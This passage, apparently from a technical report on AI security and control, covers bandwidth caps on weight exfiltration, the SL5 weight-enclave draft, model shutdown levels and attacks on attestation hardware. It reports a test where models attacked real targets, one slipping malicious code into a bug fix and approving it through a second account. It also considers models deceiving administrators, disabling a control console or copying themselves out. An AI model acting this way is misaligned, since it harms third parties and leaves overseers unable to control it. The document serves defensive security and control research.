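That model had only 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and Brown and colleagues expect larger models to compress further. For the most extreme figures, they show that the compressed weights stay close to the originals, which is weaker evidence than showing that the restored model still works well. An operator setting a cap should probably still plan for about one bit per weight, since a thief has a strong incentive to improve on the published methods.

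A cap also does little unless someone monitors the traffic. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If the daily chance is 5 per cent, compression that shortens a theft from 54 days to 8 raises its probability of success from about 6 per cent to about 66 per cent. Real detection is unlikely to be this regular, but the formula shows that compression can remove much of the cap's benefit.

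The table assumes, however, that the thief has the whole link. If genuine answers fill the cap, every stolen bit displaces part of an answer, and customers will soon complain. But operators have to set the cap for their busiest hour, so some capacity is normally spare. If average traffic is half the cap, a thief could use the other half of the 1.7 Mbit/s link without delaying anyone. The theft would then take about 109 days, or 16 with compression. A cap that followed expected demand through the day would leave less spare capacity for a thief to use.

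Combining a cap with a good guard works much better than using either alone. Suppose checks on content and matching requests forced the thief to hide data in genuine answers, and only 1 per cent of the traffic could carry hidden data. Copying the full weights over the 1.7 Mbit/s link would then take nearly 15 years, and copying the compressed weights about two years. The 1 per cent is an illustration, and the real figure would depend on how well the guard worked.

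#### Making the answers smaller

The operator can use compression too, since the cap can be lower if the answers need fewer bits. Language models are good at compressing text because they predict it well, and a predictable word takes few bits to record. Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, note that this approach reduces Wikipedia text to about a tenth of its size. When they asked a model to rewrite its answer concisely and then compressed the rewrite, the result was about 3 per cent of the size of the original answer.

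If compressing the answers let an operator cut the 1.7 Mbit/s in the example to a tenth, copying the full weights would take about 18 months and copying the compressed weights 78 days. The receiving side would need a copy of the smaller model that does the compression, and both sides would need computing time for every answer. Compressed text looks much like random data, so a guard would have to inspect the answers before compression. The compression would then have to happen in the gateway or in another device that the model's servers cannot change.

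Rinberg and colleagues also tested a far more extreme method. A small model outside the boundary answers a question, then asks a large model inside ten yes-or-no questions about its work and revises its answer. Only the ten one-bit answers have to cross the boundary, because the large model's side can run a copy of the small model to reproduce its questions. The paper reports that this recovered 23 to 72 per cent of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests, and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones.

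The small model could achieve most of that gain without the large model. In a control experiment, it answered its own questions, and the results were often similar. On a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 19 per cent of the gap alone and 23 per cent with the large model's help. On a set of competition problems, it recovered 11 per cent alone and 7 per cent with help. At present, the method is a poor substitute for sending a whole answer, so concise rewriting is a more practical way to save bandwidth.

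### What the SL5 draft requires

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes a bandwidth cap the last line of defence for its weight enclaves, the isolated subnetworks that hold protected weights. It requires hardware that limits the outbound rate, so the limit holds even if nobody notices a theft. Data too large to send under the cap must leave on encrypted physical media. The draft also requires monitoring of traffic volumes and patterns, and a search for hidden data, but does not rely on them.

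The draft gives no figure for the cap. Each organisation is supposed to calculate its own from the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. The delay needed depends on the purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses similar limits between groups of chips, meant to stop them from training one model together. A ten-hour delay might be enough for that, but it would not protect weights from theft.

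Thiergart and colleagues state that their rule assumes the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If they are not, the organisation needs other controls. A large public chatbot could easily break this assumption, as the example with a million users shows. But the draft is mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where much of a model's value comes from work inside the company. Such a laboratory can decide how much its models send out.

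The draft suggests several ways to save bandwidth:

- Put systems that need a lot of data from the model inside the enclave, so that the data never cross the boundary.
- Remove the model's thinking tokens, the working notes it writes before an answer, and send only the answer.
- Combine results or extract the necessary part before sending them.
- Send only a high-level plan for an experiment, and let less capable models outside the enclave carry it out.

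If a model writes nine thinking tokens for every token of its answer, removing the thinking tokens would reduce outbound traffic by 90 per cent. Any monitor that checks those tokens for signs of misbehaviour would then have to run inside the enclave, which would add to the software there. Sending only plans would reduce traffic further, but it would waste some of the stronger model's ability because weaker models would have to handle any problems during the experiment.

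### Anthropic's outbound limits

Anthropic has published more than most about using bandwidth limits. It introduced them in May 2025 (a date confirmed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) as part of a set of safeguards called ASL-3. The announcement, *Activating ASL-3 protections*, called the limits "preliminary" and singled them out from more than 100 security controls as unusually specific to protecting weights. The system can block suspicious traffic when it detects unusual bandwidth use.

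At that stage, the limits were not low enough to meet the aim of the SL5 draft. Anthropic expected that stealing the weights before being detected would "over time" become very difficult, even for a thief who had compromised much of the company's network. In the accompanying technical report, Anthropic said that the work had already forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. It also described the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, which might eventually become necessary.

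The limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls in a risk report. It said that they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, but did not claim that they made theft impractical. Anthropic's security programme does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new kinds of attack, so the company does not present the limits as a defence against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

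The next risk report, from August 2026, also mentions bandwidth limits. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so the bandwidth limits may or may not be among them. The published documents do not specify the size of the cap or whether dedicated hardware enforces it. The February report calls the limits "network-level restrictions", which could mean a hardware gateway or rules in a cloud company's software.

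Anthropic also has to apply bandwidth limits in many places. The February report lists the company's main models as available directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cap protects the weights only if every site that holds a copy has one, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects protection to become harder as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security. Anthropic's security roadmap of October 2026 concentrates on isolated environments and on verifying outputs. It does not mention bandwidth limits, although the public version is redacted.

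### What gets through a cap

A cap protects weights because they are large, but encryption keys and other short secrets can still get out, as they could through the leak between GPU partitions. At 1.7 Mbit/s, sending a 50-page description of a new training method takes less than a second. Such research ideas could be worth as much to a competitor as the weights.

Someone can also copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful attack if they measurably improve the other model. At 10,000 tokens each, the transcripts would take about 17 minutes to cross the link. Stolen access is a similar problem. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use several of its models, including an unreleased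 one, without taking any weights.

Harmful commands are also small, so a bandwidth cap may not stop them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested several models on a hacking exercise with access to the live internet, and ai.rud.is reports that the models acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and set up a second account to approve the change. The whole attempt might take a few hundred kilobytes of traffic, which the capped link could carry in a second or two. A guard that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have had a better chance of stopping it.

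A cap on outbound traffic does not stop hostile data from coming in. Training data can contain examples that an attacker planted to give a model a hidden flaw, and a document can contain instructions meant to hijack the agent that reads it. A one-way inbound link lets such data through too. Thiergart and colleagues require operators to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated checks and a human reviewer have approved it, but they admit that the best available checks are not good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker.

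## Physical isolation of model workloads in a data centre

Physical isolation reduces what a model's machines share with other systems, while a gateway limits what passes between them. The options range from giving a model its own server to giving it its own building, and each step removes some shared equipment but leaves the rest. Each step in the table includes the ones above it.

| Step | No longer shared with other work | Still shared |
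|---|---|---|
| A whole machine | Processors, memory, accelerators | Network, management network, power, cooling, staff |
| A separate rack or locked cage | Rack switch, power strips, access by other customers' technicians | The rest of the network, the building's power and cooling, staff |
| A separate network | Switches and cables, including those for management | A gateway to other networks, power, cooling, staff |
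| An air gap | The gateway | Power, cooling, staff, the drives that carry software in |
| A separate building | Power feed, cooling plant, walls and corridors | The public grid, suppliers, staff who work at both sites |

The first step gives the most protection against Rowhammer and cache side channels, because it stops other tenants from running code on the model's machine. The later steps mainly hinder intruders and insiders. Shared power and cooling mainly threaten availability, since someone who can switch off the chillers can stop a model without access to its network. A shared power supply is also a possible side channel.

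Operators don't have to take the steps in this order. An air-gapped rack can stand in a room full of networked racks, and two separate buildings can share a network. Every step still involves staff, so isolation always depends partly on who can enter the room and what they can carry in or out.

### Two layers in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft combines most of these steps. Its details may change, since it was still at version 0.1 after an update on 4 June 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*).

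The draft puts a laboratory's protected research on one air-gapped network. That network contains one or more weight enclaves, which hold only the systems that need the weights to train, run or fine-tune a protected model or to study its internal workings. Researchers' workstations, less sensitive models and most experiments stay on the same network but outside the enclaves.

The draft uses "air-gapped" rather loosely. It forbids any connection to the internet or another outside network, but the wider network can cover several data centres and remote offices, joined by encrypted links that may cross land the company doesn't control. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The draft also calls the enclaves "air-gapped", although requests and code enter them and answers leave through a boundary with a bandwidth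 cap.

Stricter rules apply inside an enclave:

- **Signed code only.** Machines refuse every program that is not on an approved list. Each approved program has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature, which the accelerators check for themselves. Nobody may write and run code interactively.
- **One facility per enclave.** A company can have several enclaves at different sites, but it may not connect them directly over a network.
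- **Physical media for large transfers.** Data too large for the bandwidth cap leave on encrypted drives.
- **Two people for sensitive operations.** Operations on the weights need two people's approval, and at least one of the two must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

The buildings follow rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, without windows wherever safety codes allow. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are prohibited inside. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, and equipment on the power supply hides variations in electricity use. Racks that run protected models have their own shielding, so a stray signal would have to get through two layers.

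Every workstation with access to the network must also be in one of these rooms, including any in a remote office. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A laboratory with several hundred researchers would therefore have to vet nearly all of them to the highest level or provide many escorts, which could well cost more than the shielding.

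Thiergart and colleagues leave open several questions with major cost implications: whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how much shielding the racks need, and how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression between sites. They propose that the company's own security chief certify the rooms, but ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The task force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is realistic only if suitable buildings already exist, so the first draft concentrates on construction and hardware.

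### A day of research under these rules

The draft sets no processing times, so the times in this example are illustrative. The outbound cap is 1.7 Mbit/s, as in the earlier example.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a protected model running in the enclave answers long questions badly. She asks the model to propose an experiment. It suggests training ten small models with different settings and writes the code. The plan and code come to about 100 kilobytes and cross the enclave's boundary in half a second.

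The experiment does not need the protected weights, so it runs outside the enclave, in a confined environment with few privileges. Code there can run without a full human review. The results are ready by noon, about as soon as they would be in an ordinary laboratory.

The results point to a particular part of the protected model. To check, the researcher has to record the model's internal activity, which only a program inside the enclave can do. She writes one, tries it on a less sensitive model and submits it at one o'clock for testing, review and signing, which take two hours. The program then fails because the protected model arranges its data differently from the one she practised on. In an ordinary laboratory she would fix the error and try again within minutes, but here the corrected program has to go through approval again. Three such failures add six hours, so the recording that should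 have been ready by mid-afternoon is not ready until the next day.

A one-megabyte summary of the results takes about five seconds to export. The full 200-gigabyte recording would take 11 days, so she has to analyse it inside the enclave with another signed program or arrange for it to be taken out of the building on a drive.

New data from outside cause a different delay, because people have to review whatever the automated checks in the staging area flag. If the checks wrongly flag 1 per cent of a million documents, and each takes a minute to review, one person would need about four working weeks to review them all. The draft allows an organisation to review only a sample, which is faster but lets more bad data through.

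Most of the lost time in this example comes from waiting for people, and from waiting again after every mistake. Approving general tools once and letting researchers choose the settings would reduce the waiting, but a signature guarantees less about a tool that can do more, because such a tool is closer to an interpreter.

Human review would slow research even more in the draft's main use case, a laboratory where models do much of the work. A model could propose thousands of experiments a day, far more than people could review. This is the practical reason for running model-written experiments outside the enclaves.

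The arrangement carries a security risk because unreviewed code from a possibly hostile model runs on the same network as the researchers' workstations. If that code escaped its confinement, it would have no direct access to the weights and no route to the internet, but it could interfere with other research. Under the draft, these experiments can run on either virtual machines or separate physical ones. Separate physical machines seem better for model-written code, since Rowhammer can break the isolation between virtual machines.

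### Why training across several sites may not work

Large companies may want to train one model at several sites, because a single site may not have enough electricity. In the usual method, many accelerators process different pieces of data at the same time and then combine their corrections to the weights, called gradients, before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights and two bytes per gradient, one full set of corrections comes to

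10¹² × 16 bits = 16 trillion bits.

A connection of 800 Gbit/s could carry that in 20 seconds. The 1.7 Mbit/s cap would need 109 days, for a single step.

A courier who takes ten hours to deliver a drive holding all the corrections moves data at an average of 444 Mbit/s, about 260 times the capped link's rate. But if each training step required a courier exchange, a run of 100,000 steps would take 274 years at one exchange per day.

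Each site could instead train alone for a day and merge its copy of the model with the others' overnight. The copies would diverge between merges, and the merged model might be worse than one trained normally. Thiergart and colleagues mention such daily exchanges for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, but call the idea speculative. The method probably suits reinforcement learning better than other training, because much of the computing goes into attempting the tasks, which each site can do with a slightly outdated copy.

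They also ask whether a long-distance link can ever be secure against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series. If it can, relaxing the rule may be justified. Otherwise, a laboratory that wants to train at SL5 may need one site large enough for the whole run. Such a site is easier to guard than several smaller ones, but one fire or power failure there could stop the entire run.

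### Frontier models on classified networks

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of o3, then one of the company's leading models, to the US government laboratory at Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. Keating (2026) describes the delivery in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

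By late August 2025 the model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper modules, and researchers from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories share it for work such as studying how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The classified network keeps outsiders away but does not isolate those researchers from each other. Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured leaks between GPU partitions on the Grace Hopper module (GH200), so a similar leak could matter on Venado if two users shared a GPU.

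Google sells an isolated cloud, and *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains how it is installed. Google surveys the customer's site for space, power, cooling and connectivity, and a hardware company delivers complete racks. Someone downloads the software on a computer with internet access, copies it to a portable drive, carries it in and verifies its checksum, a short code computed from the file. A matching checksum shows that the file did not change on the way, but not that the original was safe.

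The US government has approved Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped for Secret and Top Secret data. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced clearance for intelligence agency work and Top Secret military work. Palmer (2025), a Google executive, then announced approval at Impact Level 6 (IL6), the military's category for cloud systems that handle data classified up to Secret. By April 2026, Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* listed the Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash models among the approved services. It also listed tools for connecting networks, so a customer can presumably link the system to its own classified networks. The air gap separates the system from the outside world, but the customer's own staff and machines may be inside it.

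Until early 2026 Anthropic's Claude, supplied by other companies, was the only AI chatbot on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. In May 2026 the US defence department, now called the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI at IL6 and IL7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among them. Breaking Defense (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official term. It also reports that some companies had contracts while others were still settling the details, so fewer models were in use at the time than there were agreements.

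Anthropic was not among the eight, after a dispute over limits on military use. The Pentagon's technology chief told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that by September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. A model on an isolated network can evidently be replaced, but in this case it took months.

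These deployments differ in how much access the model's developer retains. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety filters and involves its own security-cleared staff. This lets OpenAI watch for misuse and keeps its models off military devices in the field, but the government has to let in OpenAI's updates and employees. A customer that hosts Google's air-gapped product controls more of the system, and Google can presumably see less of what happens there.

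Classified networks also serve to protect the government's data, whereas the SL5 draft's weight enclave serves to protect the model. If models learned from classified material, the weights would contain secrets, so protecting the data would require protecting the weights too. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reported in March 2026 that deployed models could read such data but not learn from it, and that the Pentagon was planning secure data centres for training. The deployments are therefore good evidence that frontier models can answer questions on isolated networks, but much weaker evidence about whether a company could train models and do research under SL5 rules.

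Evidence on lost productivity is limited. One US official told Vincent that work taking 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, and blamed its lack of a programming interface, email access and any way to build agents, so the difference doesn't measure the productivity lost to an air gap. The official's experience also may not be typical, because the War Department had reported in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the same platform.

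### Cutting a model off

Enclaves and air gaps isolate a model during normal operation. An operator who suspects that the model is misbehaving may want to quickly isolate it further. Guillotine has six isolation levels for this purpose.

| Level | What happens | What it takes to return |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses its approved inputs and outputs | Nothing |
| 2. Probation | The supervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more | A vote |
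| 3. Severed | The model loses all inputs and outputs, but its cores stay on for inspection | A vote |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | A vote and reconnection |
| 5. Decapitation | The system damages the cables | A vote and new cables |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | A new data centre |

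A control console manages changes to the isolation level. It is connected to the security cores by wires that the model cores cannot reach. The misbehaviour detector can raise an alarm at the console, and the supervising software can tighten the isolation but cannot loosen it. If the software fails one of its internal checks, it restarts the system at the offline level.

The console and the security cores also exchange a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and if either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline. Without this rule, a model that cut off or disabled the console could keep running unsupervised.

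Taking a machine offline destroys much of the evidence of what the model was doing, because main memory loses its contents soon after the power is cut. The severed level preserves that evidence but depends on the supervisor still working. An operator who trusts the supervisor would therefore usually stop at the severed level and investigate.

The stricter levels also depend on how well the operator has separated the model's machines from those of other customers in the building. The operator can hardly flood a hall that other customers use, and even cutting the power requires circuits that feed only the model's machines. Destroying one site leaves copies elsewhere intact, so a company with three weight enclaves would need to be able to act at all three.

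#### Seven administrators

Mickens and colleagues require seven human administrators. Any three can make the isolation stricter, but at least five must agree to relax it. These thresholds are meant to favour safety and to withstand a model that has persuaded or deceived some of the administrators.

Suppose a model had a 10 per cent chance of deceiving each administrator, independently of the others. It would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of deceiving at least five of the seven, and about a 1 in 39 chance of deceiving at least three, which would be enough to shut down a system that was working properly. Real administrators would not be independent, because a model could give all of them the same convincing argument, so the 1 in 5,700 figure is probably far too optimistic.

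The rule also makes outages longer. If each administrator has a 50 per cent chance of being reachable at a given moment, at least three are reachable 77 per cent of the time, but at least five are reachable only 23 per cent of the time. Three administrators who refuse to agree can keep a model offline indefinitely, because the remaining four are too few to bring it back online.

As written, the three-vote rule covers every stricter level, including the destruction of the data centre. Three hostile or deceived administrators could therefore cause an irreversible loss. Requiring more votes for the last two levels would reduce this risk without slowing an ordinary shutdown, since the offline level already cuts the model's network and power.

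### False alarms and lost availability

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if it checks enough events. A service that answers 10 million requests a day, with a detector that is wrong once in a million, gets ten false alarms a day. Taking the service offline for an hour after each one would add up to ten hours of downtime a day, while most users would notice little if each led only to probation. The several levels are therefore the design's main protection against false alarms, provided that the operator reserves the strict levels for strong evidence.

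A hostile user could also stop the service by sending requests that make the model appear to misbehave until the alarms trigger a shutdown. An operator can make this harder by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector then misses more real misbehaviour.

The pressure to switch off parts of a safety system is likely to grow as people rely on a model. At Los Alamos, demand was overwhelming from the start, and one member of staff told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Users who depend on a model will object if the safety system interrupts their work every few days, and managers may give in.

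The heartbeat can also fail for harmless reasons. If a loose cable or a software fault interrupts it once every five years on each machine, a cluster of 1,000 machines will have 200 interruptions a year, or about one every 44 hours. Data centres routinely lose single machines for a while, but a large model runs across many machines at once, so losing one may stop the whole copy. Mickens and colleagues do not specify whether a missing heartbeat shuts down one machine or the entire system. The SL5 draft has a similar problem with encryption devices that block all traffic when they fail, and it lists backup arrangements for them as an open question.

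Duplicate control wires would prevent some of these interruptions. The system could also wait for several missed signals before acting, but a model that had disabled the console could act freely during the wait. The acceptable delay depends on the network's speed. In 30 seconds, the trillion-weight model in the earlier example could copy itself out three times over an uncapped 800 Gbit/s connection. With a 1.7 Mbit/s cap, it could send only about six megabytes, less than 0.001 per cent of its weights.

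## Whether the security hardware can be trusted

With security cores, gateways and protected accelerators, a cluster's security depends on a few small components rather than a large body of software. Small components are easier to check, but an attacker who takes one over gains access to everything it protects. For example, a core that can pause any model and read its memory would be one of the best targets in the cluster.

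Mistakes in these components can also be permanent. The first code a processor runs after power-up usually comes from a boot ROM, whose contents the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. An update can replace the firmware that runs afterwards but not the boot ROM, so a flaw there lasts until someone replaces the chip.

### How attestation works

An intruder who controls a server can make its software falsely report that the server is secure. Attestation instead gets evidence of the server's state from its hardware. A laboratory could use attestation to check a server in another building before sending it the decryption key for a model's weights.

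1. During manufacture, the chip maker stores a secret number in the chip, often in fuses that nobody should be able to read or change later. The maker also issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the boot ROM checks the maker's signature on the next piece of firmware. It also records a hash of that firmware, a short code that changes if any part of the firmware changes. Each piece then does the same for the one after it, which is called measured boot.
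3. The laboratory sends the chip a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the recorded hashes and the firmware version. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report.
4. The laboratory traces the signature back to the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of software it has approved.
5. If everything matches, the laboratory sends the decryption key.

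AMD outlines a similar sequence for its server processors and leaves the last decision to the customer.

The firmware version needs protection of its own. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that older AMD processors signed every report with the same key, whatever firmware they ran. An attacker could install an old version with a known flaw, steal the key and then claim to be running the latest version. AMD's newer processors derive a different key for each version. They start from a secret root seed and apply a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Leaving out some details, the number of repetitions for version *v* is 255 − *v*:

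- version 10: 245 repetitions
- version 12: 243 repetitions

Someone who steals the version 10 value would have to reverse two steps to sign as version 12. The steps are easy to compute in the forward direction, so newer firmware can still prove that it could run as an older version.

### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation report proves that someone holding a key certified by the manufacturer signed a statement about which software a chip had loaded. Normally only the chip holds that key. The report does not prove that the approved software has no flaws. GPUBreach exploited errors in a driver that NVIDIA had released, so a server with that driver could pass the check and still be vulnerable to the attack.

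The hashes also describe the software as it was at start-up. If a bit flip changes the code in memory an hour later, the recorded hash stays the same. Thiergart and colleagues require continuous checks, with logs that reveal tampering. The checks would expose a server that had restarted with different firmware, but probably not one whose memory had changed since it started. A report also doesn't normally show where the chip is, or whether someone has attached a probe to the circuit board.

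Two of the designs in earlier sections depend heavily on attestation. Mickens and colleagues want the control console to check a machine's hardware and hypervisor before it loads a model there. In the SL5 draft, accelerators check each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host. In either design, an attacker who could forge an attestation report might receive the weights on an unprotected machine.

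### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that cheap equipment could defeat the memory encryption that this kind of attestation relies on. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for observing encrypted traffic to DDR5 memory for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a device at around $170,000. The team used it on servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. On an Intel machine with fully up-to-date status, they extracted a key that certifies attestation reports, which let them sign false reports for any machine. On the AMD system, they recovered signing keys from cryptographic software inside a confidential virtual machine.

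The attack also got past NVIDIA's confidential computing without a probe on the GPU. HBM sits in the same package as the GPU, so there is no memory slot for an interposer. But the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's. The team presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as its own, then ran AI workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

The other attack, Battering RAM, used an interposer that cost less than 50 euros. According to KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, the device manipulates the signals to memory so that an attacker can reach protected locations on both Intel and AMD servers. Intel confirms that the attacker can read and write memory that its SGX system protects. KU Leuven adds that the attack leaves no trace, and that an attacker could get access to the motherboard through maintenance staff or government surveillance.

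Both attacks exploit a trade-off in how server processors encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that the encryption is deterministic, so repeated data can produce recognisable patterns. Intel's earlier memory encryption for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 MB, and Intel wanted to protect a terabyte. Intel has told the researchers that a processor update cannot change the encryption circuit.

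#### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD replied that attacks of this kind are outside their threat models. Intel does not plan to list Battering RAM as a formal vulnerability, but it recommends an integrity mode on its recent server processors, which gives additional protection against that attack. The mode probably does little against TEE.fail, because an attacker who only observes the traffic makes no changes for it to detect. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announced no mitigations for Battering RAM, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced none for TEE.fail.

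Whether manufacturers can reasonably assume that their hardware is physically protected depends on who controls the building. A weight enclave in a guarded room already has this protection. A customer who uses attestation because it distrusts the cloud company lacks it, since that company's staff can open the servers. The problem is worse for an international agreement in which countries use attestation to prove how they have used their own chips, because the country under suspicion owns the building.

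The equipment's low price matters mainly for the insider threat, because one dishonest technician with administrator rights could afford it. The price makes little difference to a state with a billion-dollar budget.

### A flaw in a security processor

AMD's server processors contain a small separate core, the AMD Secure Processor, which manages memory encryption keys and signs attestation reports. Shen and Qin used a software-only attack to run their own code on this core in EPYC processors code-named Milan, the first generation to use a different signing key for each firmware version. They recovered the root seed, which is enough to compute the key for every version, so they could forge a report for firmware that the server was not running.

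AMD assumed that old firmware would have flaws and designed the scheme to make those flaws harmless to newer versions. The one-way function worked, but the hardware did not properly protect the fuses that held the seed, so code running on old firmware could still access the seed.

The attack begins with a boot ROM flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls it a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware released since then. That is reassuring for a company that controls the firmware on its own servers. But a dishonest host can still load the old firmware, because the boot ROM accepts it, and once the host has the seed, its customers can no longer rely on reports from that server. When Shen and Qin reported the problem with the fuses, AMD replied in April 2026 that the problem needed no action because the attack depended on the earlier flaw.

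The experiments used one Milan model, so they don't show that later generations protect the seed as badly. But later generations have had other problems. In *BreakFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) attacked Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, again without physical access. A hostile hypervisor could change the chip's internal connections so that the security processor altered protected settings for it. The researchers forged attestation reports and switched a confidential virtual machine into debug mode, and both attacks worked every time.

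They blame this partly on excessive privilege, because the security processor used its full rights even for memory operations that did not need them. The same danger applies to a Guillotine security core, which would have full control over the model cores while handling their requests. A model might be able to misuse that control without running code on the security core.

AMD accepted this report as within its threat model. AMD (2026) lists firmware fixes, the first of which the company sent to server makers in November 2025, nearly six months before the attack became public. It also lists the firmware versions that customers should require in attestation reports. Attestation lets a customer refuse to send secrets to a server that lacks the fix.

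In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described fixes for another possible way to run code on the security processor. That attack needs physical access, so AMD could have declined to fix it, as it did with the memory-bus attacks. Evidently, a manufacturer may fix a physical attack when an update can stop it.

### Flaws in management controllers

A server's management controller gives staff a second way to control the server, even when the main operating system is not running, and it is often poorly protected. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC controller software to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, the first management-controller flaw to be listed there. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the login remotely, according to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, the company that disclosed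 it. CISA's listing is based on evidence of real attacks, unlike the laboratory demonstrations on memory buses and security processors.

Controllers from other suppliers have had serious flaws too. Supermicro released patches in January 2025 for errors in how its controllers check new firmware. Ivanov (2025), at the security company Binarly, described a way around one of those patches and a similar flaw that also bypassed the root of trust, the hardware-based check meant to reject unauthorised firmware. Binarly (2026) then bypassed the next fixes, and Supermicro released further patches in January 2026. NVIDIA's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in a controller firmware package common in data-centre servers and wrote nine working exploits.

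InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) reported in August that weak firmware and old management protocols could expose thousands of enterprise servers.

A compromised controller may also help an attacker reach other security hardware. Shen and Qin installed firmware through the controller on their test server, and they list this among the ways a real attacker could install it. An operator who relies on the CPU's security processor therefore has to protect the controller too, even though the two are separate chips.

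### Matching countermeasures to failures

No single countermeasure covers all of these cases. The last column of the table gives the one most likely to have helped in each case, based on the nature of the flaw and not on testing.

| Failure | Access the attacker needs | Can an update fix it? | Most relevant countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail and Battering RAM | Motherboard and administrator rights | Not fully | Tamper protection and a list of known chips |
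| Root seed on AMD Milan | Administrator rights on the host | Not in existing chips | Outside review of the hardware design |
| BreakFAST | Control of the hypervisor | Yes | Review or proof of access rules across the whole chip |
| MegaRAC login bypass | Network route to the controller | Yes | Separate management network |

#### Tamper protection and known chips

Tamper protection addresses probes, substituted parts and other physical interference. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, for instance through a broken seal. A tamper-responsive one reacts immediately, usually by erasing its keys. Thiergart and colleagues want protection around every place where an accelerator holds unencrypted data, including its compute cores and memory. Protecting only the key store would not be enough, because the weights have to be decrypted before the accelerator can compute with them.

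Mickens and colleagues also want people to inspect the hardware periodically. They worry that a model might persuade a technician to modify a machine, so they want inspectors to look for added equipment as well as damage to existing parts. Neither proposal includes tests of an enclosure against skilled attackers. An inspector could find an interposer still in place, but not one removed the night before, unless a seal or a camera had recorded the technician's visit. Enclosures that erase their keys would respond sooner, but a faulty sensor could take a working machine out of service.

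A laboratory can guard against stolen attestation keys by keeping a list of known chips. It records each processor's identity on delivery and accepts reports only from processors on the list, so it rejects reports signed with a key extracted from a server elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists, or checks that a server is in a trustworthy data centre. The list gives no protection if a thief extracts a key from one of the laboratory's own chips, so the laboratory also has to remove chips from the list when they leave the building.

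#### Different suppliers and checks on deliveries

The SL5 draft's pairs of encryptors address a flaw or backdoor in one manufacturer's product. They follow a US National Security Agency (NSA) practice called the "Rule of Two". If an attacker had a 5 per cent chance of defeating each device, independently, the chance of defeating both would be

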